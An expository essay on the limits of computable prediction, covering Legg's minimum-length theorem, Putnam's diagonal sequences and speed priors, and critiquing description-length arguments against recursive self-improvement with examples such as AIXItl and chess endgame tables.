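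Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random bits come first. A slightly longer one tries every combination of an opening section and a repeating block until it finds one that fits the data. It learns any sequence that eventually repeats, including a million-bit image repeated endlessly. These examples leave open whether one short predictor could learn every computable sequence.

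### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor, however long its program, can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such predictor, he constructed a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. The predictor gets every bit wrong, and the sequence is computable because the predictor is.

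Suppose the predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and after that guesses that the last bit will repeat. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the guess, so the first bit is 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, and the sequence continues as 101010 without end.

| Predictor | Opposite sequence |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 11111111… |
| Repeat the last bit (0 at the start) | 10101010… |
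| Repeat the bit before last (0 for the first two bits) | 11001100… |

The predictor that looks for repeating blocks would learn all three of these sequences. Its opposite sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, because otherwise the predictor would learn it.

The opposite sequence is computable, and its program is only slightly longer than the predictor. It consists of the predictor and a few instructions that flip each guess and feed the result back in. These instructions have the same length c for every predictor p, so

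$$K(\text{opposite sequence of } p) \le K(p) + c.$$

Legg added to Putnam's argument by keeping track of this program's length. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) explain in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that guessing at random doesn't help the predictor. A program can simulate a random predictor to estimate the chance of each guess and then print the less likely bit, so the predictor is right only about half the time.

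One sequence can also defeat several predictors at once. For example, a new predictor can combine "always guess 0" and "repeat the last bit" by copying whichever has made fewer errors so far (the first one, if they are tied). The sequence whose every bit is the opposite of what this new predictor guesses is 110110110…, and each of the two simpler predictors keeps getting two-thirds of its bits wrong. Legg applies this method to all predictors shorter than n bits to construct a single sequence, with a complexity of little more than n, that none of them can learn.

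### A minimum length

The main theorem now takes only a few lines. Suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own opposite sequence, so the complexity of that sequence must be greater than n. But that complexity is at most K(p) + c. Therefore

$$K(p) > n - c.$$

If c is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 needs more than 9,900 bits. Length is therefore necessary for a powerful predictor, but not sufficient. Legg notes that the proof also works for measures of complexity that count time or memory, because flipping a bit takes almost no time or memory.

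The minimum is nearly exact, since Legg also constructs a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns all these sequences. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. Among those h programs, it finds the first whose output matches the data and predicts that program's next bit.

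Suppose there are only four programs. A prints 0101… forever, B prints 0000… forever, C prints 01 and then hangs, and D prints nothing, so h is 2. After seeing 01, the predictor waits until two programs have printed three bits. These must be A and B. Only A matches the data, so the predictor guesses 0. Without h, it couldn't tell whether to keep waiting for C and D.

The number h, which counts the programs of at most n bits that print forever, is below 2^(n+1), so it takes up to n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, that comes to about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code. Although h has a short definition, no program can compute it for every n. It also can't be compressed much, because the predictor would then be shorter than the theorem allows.

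### What no proof can certify

Legg also proves that, beyond some threshold, nobody can prove of any particular predictor that it has this power. To see why, fix a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof. Write a program that goes through all proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then prints that predictor. This search program contains the axioms and rules, a little code, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the predictor's complexity would be no greater than the length of the search program. For large n, that is far less than the theorem requires, so the search can't succeed. (Legg asks only that the system be consistent, but the argument needs whatever the system proves about predictors to be true.)

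Chaitin had used the same device to prove that mathematics is incomplete. Bédard traces it to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in 19 syllables.

Legg estimates that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems and reference machines. He gives no calculation, but if, for example, the search program took 900 bits, the number n took 20, and c were 100, the threshold would be about 1,020 bits.

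Legg concludes from this that no one can discover extremely powerful predictors through mathematics, and that work on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. But the theorem rules out only proofs that a predictor learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity, and a weaker guarantee may have a short proof. For any n, one can even use Legg's construction with each possible value of h to write out a finite list of programs that certainly includes a predictor with the full power, though above the threshold no proof can identify which program it is.

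### Short predictors that take more time

The sequences that make long predictors necessary are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short program learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. It does so by brute force:

1. After seeing n bits, run every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps.
2. Keep those that have printed the observed bits and at least one more.
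3. Predict the next bit of the first program on the list, with shorter programs listed first.

This predictor doesn't need h because it stops waiting for a program when the time limit runs out. As n grows, it tries longer programs and gives them more time, so the right program eventually enters the search. Every wrong program ahead of it on the list either makes a mistake or stops printing, and drops out.

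The limit of 2^n steps is generous. It allows about 10^30 steps for the 100th bit and about 2 × 10^90 for the 300th, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program of almost the same length could use a limit of 2^(2^n). But the predictor takes far too long to be useful. After 30 bits, it needs about 5 × 10^18 steps for its next guess, which would take about five seconds on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second. After 60 bits, the same machine would need about 170 billion years.

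This predictor also has an opposite sequence, and a short program can print it. This is not a contradiction, because that program has to run the predictor repeatedly and therefore exceeds the limit of 2^n steps.

Time limits matter for all predictors that always answer. *Mechanical Turkeys* (Belot, 2025) describes a 1972 result by Bārzdiņš that one such predictor can learn a whole set of sequences exactly when a single program can print any bit of any sequence in some list that includes them all. By a theorem of Blum and Blum, this is equivalent to one computable time limit, in a suitable sense, covering the whole set. This would naturally explain Legg's minimum length, because a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n needs a time limit long enough for all of them, and specifying such a limit takes about n bits.

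If the missing information is about running time, learning should be easier when the learner can watch the computation. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) studies learners that see how many steps a machine takes and how it interacts with its surroundings, but not its internal state. The paper shows that, for these learners, learning any computable function reduces to the simpler problem of learning finite-state machines.

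### How many errors come first

Legg's definition doesn't take into account how many errors a predictor makes before it stops making them. The brute-force predictor follows one program at a time, so it may make a separate error for each wrong program it tries. Legg and colleagues show that if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−20), a predictor that averages over all hypotheses has a total error of at most about 14, while the bound for a predictor that follows only the most probable hypothesis is about 22 million.

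Legg suggested limiting the time available to both the sequences and the predictors, and also measuring how quickly the predictors learn. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) made progress on this in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. A speed prior gives less weight to slow programs. Theirs divides Solomonoff's weight by the running time:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{\text{time}(p, x)}.$$

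Doubling a program's running time therefore reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 25-bit program that takes 10 steps gets about three times the weight of a 20-bit program that takes 1,000.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data and takes n² steps to print n bits. After a million bits, its weight is at least 2^(−100) divided by 10^12, or about 2^(−140). Every wrong guess at least halves the total weight of the programs that still fit the data, so the predictor makes at most about 140 errors. This limit grows only with the logarithm of n. The same is true for every sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

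The formula for this predictor is short and computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can evaluate it in polynomial time. Their method takes doubly exponential time in general, and exponential time on sequences that are easy to compute. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior takes polynomial time on those sequences. It has the same kind of error bound for deterministic data, but Filan and colleagues left open how well it predicts random data.

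### Why AIXItl can be so short

Legg's theorem applies to AIXItl when it is used as a predictor and rewarded for each correct bit. This holds even though its program consists of only fixed search code and a few dozen bits for its three limits. If some setting of the limits let AIXItl learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the whole program would need at least n − c bits. The search code stays the same size, so describing the limits would take about n bits.

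Making the limits large is not enough, because a huge number can have a short description. For example, 2^(2^1000) takes only a few characters to write. If raising a sufficient time limit never did any harm, the limit would have to exceed every number that a program much shorter than n bits can print. Otherwise, one of those numbers would also be a sufficient limit, and it would have a shorter description.

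No fixed setting would be enough once n is large enough to include some sequences whose bits take longer and longer to compute, because AIXItl allows the same amount of time for every action. The opposite sequence of the brute-force predictor is one example, although a short program prints it. AIXItl's limits would have to grow as it runs, and the rule for increasing them would have to contain the missing n bits.

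### Predictors that may never answer

The strongest challenge to Legg's conclusion targets the requirement that a predictor output a prediction after every possible string. Belot describes a short program, based on a 1975 result by Podnieks, that doesn't always output one. On every computable sequence, the share of bits it fails to predict correctly shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer.

The program works through a numbered list of all machines. After n bits, it runs those numbered up to log₂ n, looking for one that reproduces the data and gives a next bit. If machine number N generates the sequence, the program always answers after the first 2^N bits. Each machine can cause at most one wrong guess, because it no longer fits the data afterwards. The program therefore fails, by guessing wrong or not answering, at most 2^N + log₂ n times in the first n bits. If N is 20, that is about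 a million failures in the first billion bits, or 0.1%.

A short program can be fully general if one accepts occasional errors and, early on, no answer at all. When the program has no answer, it keeps running, and no general method can distinguish this from a slow search. Someone who needs a guess by a deadline has to make the program answer every time, and Legg's theorem then applies again. Belot also shows that even predictors that may fail to answer can't learn every computable sequence in Legg's sense, which requires that errors eventually stop.

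For predictors that always answer, Belot (2020) proves a stronger negative result in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, that failure is incomparably more common than success whatever the method. *Mechanical Turkeys* explains what "common" means with a game in which two players take turns adding bits to a sequence. The first player wants a predictor to do better than chance on the finished sequence, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by adding bits that the predictor gets wrong until its success rate falls below one-third. If the predictor got the first 1,000 bits right, 2,001 more bits are enough.

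Unlike a universal prior, this way of counting doesn't give simple sequences more weight. A predictor could therefore fail on most sequences, in Belot's sense of "most", and still do well on the simple ones that have most of the weight under a universal prior.

### From prediction to reward

Legg argues that the theorems also apply to agents that seek reward, because an agent can choose good actions only by predicting, at least implicitly, which ones will earn reward. The argument is exact for environments in which each action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. Turning any sequence into such an environment takes only a few extra instructions, so a computable agent that eventually acts optimally in every environment of complexity up to n must learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to slightly less than n. Its own program must therefore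 be about that long.

Other environments demand much less prediction. If every action earns the same reward, the agent can ignore the data, however complex they are.

A high Legg-Hutter score is a much weaker standard than eventually acting optimally in every environment up to a certain complexity. An environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so an agent that earns nothing there loses almost none of its score. Legg acknowledged in his thesis that no known theorem limited the score of computable agents, though he considered such a limit conceivable. Leike and Hutter later used lookup tables to show that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which rules out any fixed gap. Legg's theorem doesn't determine how long a program must be to come within a given margin of that score.

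## What AIXI shows about self-improvement arguments based on description length

A program that rewrites itself without any input can add almost nothing to its own complexity K, however often it does so. AIXI and its computable versions show why this doesn't imply that the program must stay close to its starting level of intelligence. Legg's theorem that a very general computable predictor must be long resembles an older argument against self-improving AI, which reaches that conclusion by assuming that greater intelligence requires greater complexity.

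### The bound on a program that rewrites itself

Suppose a program P prints a new version of itself, the new version prints another, and so on for s rewrites. To reproduce the last version, nobody has to store it. A short driver program can contain P and the number s, run P, run whatever P prints, and stop after s rounds. If P_s is the last version, then

$$K(P_s) \le K(P) + \log_2 s + 2\log_2\log_2 s + c.$$

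The first logarithm is the number of bits needed to write the number s, the next term is the number of bits needed to mark where s ends, and c is the fixed length of the driver. After a billion rewrites, the two terms for s add up to about 40 bits, the size of five characters of text.

The proof holds no matter how clever the rewriting is. P may run experiments on copies of itself, breed them in competition, or prove theorems about them. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of a simulated evolution with 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth. The winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors, but its K is hardly higher than that of the program specifying the contest.

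### How the argument developed

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, posted *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) to the SL4 mailing list, an early forum for debates about advanced AI. Mahoney asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent, with no outside test or advice. Mahoney argued against the idea, saying among other things that a Turing machine can't output a machine of greater complexity, and that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be that intelligent.

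Taken literally, the first claim is false. McCabe (2008), in a reply on the list, quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc in which a machine prints a copy of itself, changing only the model number, which it increases by one. The machine has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many programs are as short as the original, so some descendant must be more complex. This shows that the bound needs its logarithmic term, and that a program can become more complex without gaining any ability, because the extra bits only record the model number.

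In September 2008 Mahoney posted a self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial", with a draft paper. Yampolskiy summarises the paper's model in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it runs longer. A self-improving program starts an endless sequence in which each program prints a better one. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

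But every program in Mahoney's sequence is, by definition, better at its goal than the one before, so the model allows endless improvement with almost no growth in complexity. Denis (2008), another member of the list, objected that a self-rewriting program can do nothing an ordinary program can't do by changing its data. Mahoney agreed. Under the paper's definitions, a self-rewriting program was no different from a simple program that would do better with more time.

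Mahoney then suggested reserving the term for improvement that uses no information beyond what was available at the start. Computer-aided design of faster computers might qualify, but machine learning, education and evolution would not. The bound applies to self-improvement in this narrow sense, which excludes most of the known ways people and programs improve.

A longer survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), calls it an open problem whether a system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". The argument needs the premise in that phrase, that a more capable system must be more complex. Yet the same survey lists solving the same problems faster as a kind of improvement, and a faster program needn't be more complex.

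The argument later reappeared on Twitter, and a discussion on the LessWrong forum took up the same premise. One participant compared two versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. One version has played a single game and the other has played 10^20. The source code that describes them differs only in the few characters that give the number of games, but only the second version can play well right now.

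### More capability without more complexity

Legg's theorem seems to support the premise, since a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n. Together with the bound on rewriting, the theorem limits what a program can achieve without input. If P has a complexity of 8 million bits, or one megabyte, then even after a billion rewrites, no successor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n if n is much larger than 8 million bits.

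But the theorem gives only the minimum complexity needed for one very demanding ability. A program of 8 million bits may be far from the most capable program of its length, and the theorem doesn't rule out its turning into a better one. Yudkowsky points out that "more complexity brings more ability" doesn't follow from "this ability requires complexity". Adding random bits to a program, for example, would raise K without making the program more capable.

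*Complexity and Intelligence* describes a thought experiment in which a 400-bit program simulates a whole universe. Intelligent life evolves in it, develops science and, after an immense time, forms a civilisation that spans galaxies. Nothing this civilisation learns adds to the 400 bits. The person who wrote the program has a much higher complexity, because singling out one human brain takes far more than 400 bits, but the civilisation would be far better at mathematics.

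AIXI is a more precise counterexample to the claim that more capable agents always need longer descriptions. It has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, yet its definition fits on one line.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that AIXI isn't a program. The bound concerns the length of programs, and one line is the length of AIXI's definition. AIXI alone therefore can't show that a short *program* can be highly capable.

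AIXItl is a program, so it has a description length, K. It consists of fixed search code and three numbers that set its limits, and it can serve as a model of self-improvement. Suppose AIXItl rewrites itself by doubling all three limits. After 100 rewrites, each limit is about 10^30 times as large, but K has grown by only the few bits needed to write down the number 100. With each rewrite, AIXItl considers more agent programs, gives them more time and accepts longer proofs, so the highest reward it can justify never falls and may rise.

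AIXItl's optimality theorem ranks programs by the reward estimates they output, so AIXItl's actual performance remains uncertain. Legg's brute-force predictor avoids this problem. It is also short, and it eventually learns to predict every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2^n steps.

The premise fails whether or not capability depends on speed. If speed doesn't count, AIXItl and the brute-force predictor are short programs with very general abilities. Both are useless, because they would take longer than the age of the universe to do anything interesting. But if a program that needs 10^39 steps per action doesn't count as capable, then capability depends on speed. A successor with the same K that gives the same answers sooner is then more capable, and the bound on K doesn't rule it out.

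### A chess endgame

The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. An endgame table lists these results for every position with a few pieces left. A program can produce one by working backwards:

1. Mark every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
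3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

In the chess endgame of king, rook, bishop and knight against king, rook and bishop, there are seven pieces on 64 squares and either player can be to move. That gives 2 × 64^7 arrangements, or about 8.8 trillion, though some are impossible and symmetry would remove others. At two bits for each result, the table takes up 2.2 terabytes. There are hundreds of other sets of seven pieces, so a complete collection takes many terabytes even when compressed.

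Suppose that the program that generates the table is 10 kilobytes long, or 80,000 bits, and spends 1,000 steps on each arrangement. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the two ways of answering a question about this ending compare as follows:

| | Generator only | Generator with its finished table |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 80,000 | About 17.6 trillion |
| Complexity K | At most 80,000 | At most 80,000 plus a small constant |
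| Time to answer | About 100 days | A fraction of a second |

K is almost the same in both columns because the generator is a short description of the table. In a timed game, however, only the program with the table can use what the rules imply. A program that starts in the first column can reach the second by running for 100 days and saving the result. It can then play this ending perfectly at any normal speed, even though it rewrote itself without input and its K barely changed.

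This also answers Mahoney's claim that an agent able to build a more intelligent one must already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents a similar argument as a proof. If a program can't solve a problem but its rewritten version can, the rewriting counts as part of the original program's solution, so the original could solve it after all. In that sense the generator could always play the ending, but it needed 100 days before its first move.

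Yampolskiy also predicts that self-improving systems will converge on a practical agent similar to AIXI, because they will shrink their code to run faster. But the endgame program becomes faster by growing from 80,000 bits to 17.6 trillion, and compressing the table back into its generator would make it slow again.

### Why Levin's Kt barely helps

One might try to repair the argument with a measure of complexity that charges for time. The best known is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

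$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \,:\, U(p)=x} \big\{\ell(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\big\}.$$

The endgame table takes about 8.8 × 10^15 steps to produce, which adds 53 bits to the 80,000.

A table for the whole of chess would have to cover about 10^45 positions. Even at one step per position, a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 3 × 10^19 years, roughly two billion times the age of the universe. But the base-2 logarithm of 10^45 is about 150, so all that time adds no more to Kt than making the program 19 characters longer would.

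The logarithm does make sense for Levin search, where adding one bit to a program's length doubles the search time, as does doubling the program's running time. Kt is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard an object is to find by search, but we can't use it to tell whether an agent will have its answer before a deadline.

A claim about capability therefore has to include a time budget. "This program can play the ending" is incomplete without a limit, such as one minute per move on this machine. With that limit, the claim is true of the table but false of the generator.

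### Measuring improvement as less work

*From Grind to Grasp* builds this idea into its definitions. It defines a system's "grasp" of a task as what the system can achieve for each amount of work, given a limit on the information it receives with the task. It also defines work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest input with which a system can reach a result within a given amount of work.

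Under a time limit, greater capability sometimes does require greater length. The paper constructs a list of T yes-or-no answers that a short program can generate. It proves that if a system must answer each question from the same saved state, within a time limit that grows no faster than a fixed power of T, that state must contain at least about T/2 bits. For a trillion answers, that is 500 billion bits, even though the list has a tiny K.

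This supports part of the premise, but the argument still fails because, given enough time beforehand, a program can work out the bits that a deadline makes necessary. The bound on self-rewriting limits K, which ignores time, but does not limit work-bounded complexity.

Greater speed doesn't always take more storage either. In another example from the paper, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell is replaced by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as it is here, the starting values in between cancel out, and the answer is the sum of the cell's own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut needs one pass along the row and one addition, and its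 code needn't be any longer.

Neither the endgame table nor the shortcut makes the next improvement easier to find. *From Grind to Grasp* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for sequences in which each improvement does make the next one easier. Each system must help build the next one, which must then need less work for another gain of the same size or achieve a larger gain with the same work. This requirement implies a limit that depends on work and not on program length. If an improvement of a given size takes 1,000 steps at first, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times, since each reduction is at least one step. After that, the system has to move on to bigger improvements or use more information.

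Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, makes a similar distinction without measuring length. Lu proves that a self-revising program can decide only problems that are computable from the resources it can consult, even if it rewrites the procedure by which it improves itself. An ordinary program therefore cannot solve the halting problem by revising itself. But the theorem does not limit practical improvement. In one of Lu's examples, an agent keeps adding answers to a stored table and uses a slow method for everything else, so it can keep extending the range of questions it answers quickly forever.

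### What has to come from outside

The complexity argument holds for information that can't be deduced. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, a program can't find out how it landed by thinking harder, and neither can any successor it designs. Lu proves more generally that if two situations look exactly alike to an agent but require different answers, no rule can get both right until a new observation distinguishes them.

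Lu also works out how much information an agent needs in a simple case, where a learner must identify a teacher's hidden rule by asking only yes-or-no questions. If 12 bits of the rule are unknown, the learner needs 12 answers in the worst case, because 11 answers can distinguish at most 2^11 rules. The learner can't reduce that number by rewriting itself between questions.

Self-revision can still change which questions the learner asks first. In Lu's experiment with 12-bit rules, the most common kinds of input changed partway through. After the change, a learner that revised how it chose questions could answer an average of 50% of inputs with certainty over the learning period, compared with 9% for a learner that kept its old method. A simple fixed rule that picked the most useful question from the current sample averaged 53% and took less than a tenth of the operations that revision did.

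Zenil and colleagues stress a different need for outside information. They point out that if a model trains its successor only to reproduce its own outputs, perfect training yields the same model again. Imperfect training yields a different model, but not necessarily a better one, so an independent check is needed to determine whether it is better. For claims about the world, that check is observation and experiment. In mathematics and programming, it can be a proof checker or a set of tests.

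An AI system can have such checks and still work without human help, since it can read instruments and run experiments itself. The bound on K doesn't apply to a system like that, because each observation can add to its complexity. McCabe thought this made the issue moot, because any real device receives enormously complex input.

### Evolved knowledge and the number of wisdom

Hutter thinks that, in theory, intelligence can be condensed into a few formulas, since AIXI is simple and seems to meet every need. Many AI researchers, he wrote in 2003, believe instead that intelligence comes from combining many methods with a great deal of explicit knowledge. In practice, he agrees with them that designers should supply special-purpose methods from the start to save computation, many of them for simplifying what the agent sees and does.

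Teachers can give AIXI knowledge about the world in its first few cycles, in any format that a short program can interpret, so its definition doesn't have to include that knowledge. If this information, z, makes the environment μ easy to describe, the limit on AIXI's prediction errors depends on K(μ | z), the length of the shortest description of the environment for someone who already has z. Hutter admits that this blurs the line between building an agent and training it. Teachers could also supply special-purpose methods as the first input, but he says it would be cheating to claim that such an agent had none built in.

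The objection to simplicity that Hutter takes most seriously concerns the halting probability Ω, which he calls the "number of wisdom". Its first n bits determine which programs of up to n bits eventually stop. To find out which, one runs all programs in parallel and adds up the weights of those that stop, until the total matches the known bits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never stop. With a thousand bits, one could answer around 2^1000 halting questions, although the time needed grows faster with n than any computable function.

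The complexity argument holds exactly for the bits of Ω. They are incompressible, so a program without input can never print many more correct ones than its own K, however often it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit, that a mind without senses shouldn't be able to work out the longest time a 100-state Turing machine can run before it halts.

Hutter speculates that evolution, with its vast computing power, might have written something like Ω into human genes, where it now guides our reasoning. Intelligence could then be complicated, and a short algorithm might take far too long to evolve towards it. Designers could copy the information from genes or brains into an AI system. But Hutter concedes that the theory would then lack the important part, and that nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition, even in principle.

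Evolution is unlikely to have found many bits of Ω, because no amount of trial and error can confirm that a program will run forever. It could much more easily have stored the results of a very long search for what works on Earth, as an endgame table stores the results of a long computation. Such results needn't take up much space. Mahoney estimated the genetic information behind the human brain at about 10^7 bits, a little over a megabyte. A computer can easily store that many bits, but a blind search for the right ones would have 2^(10^7) candidates.
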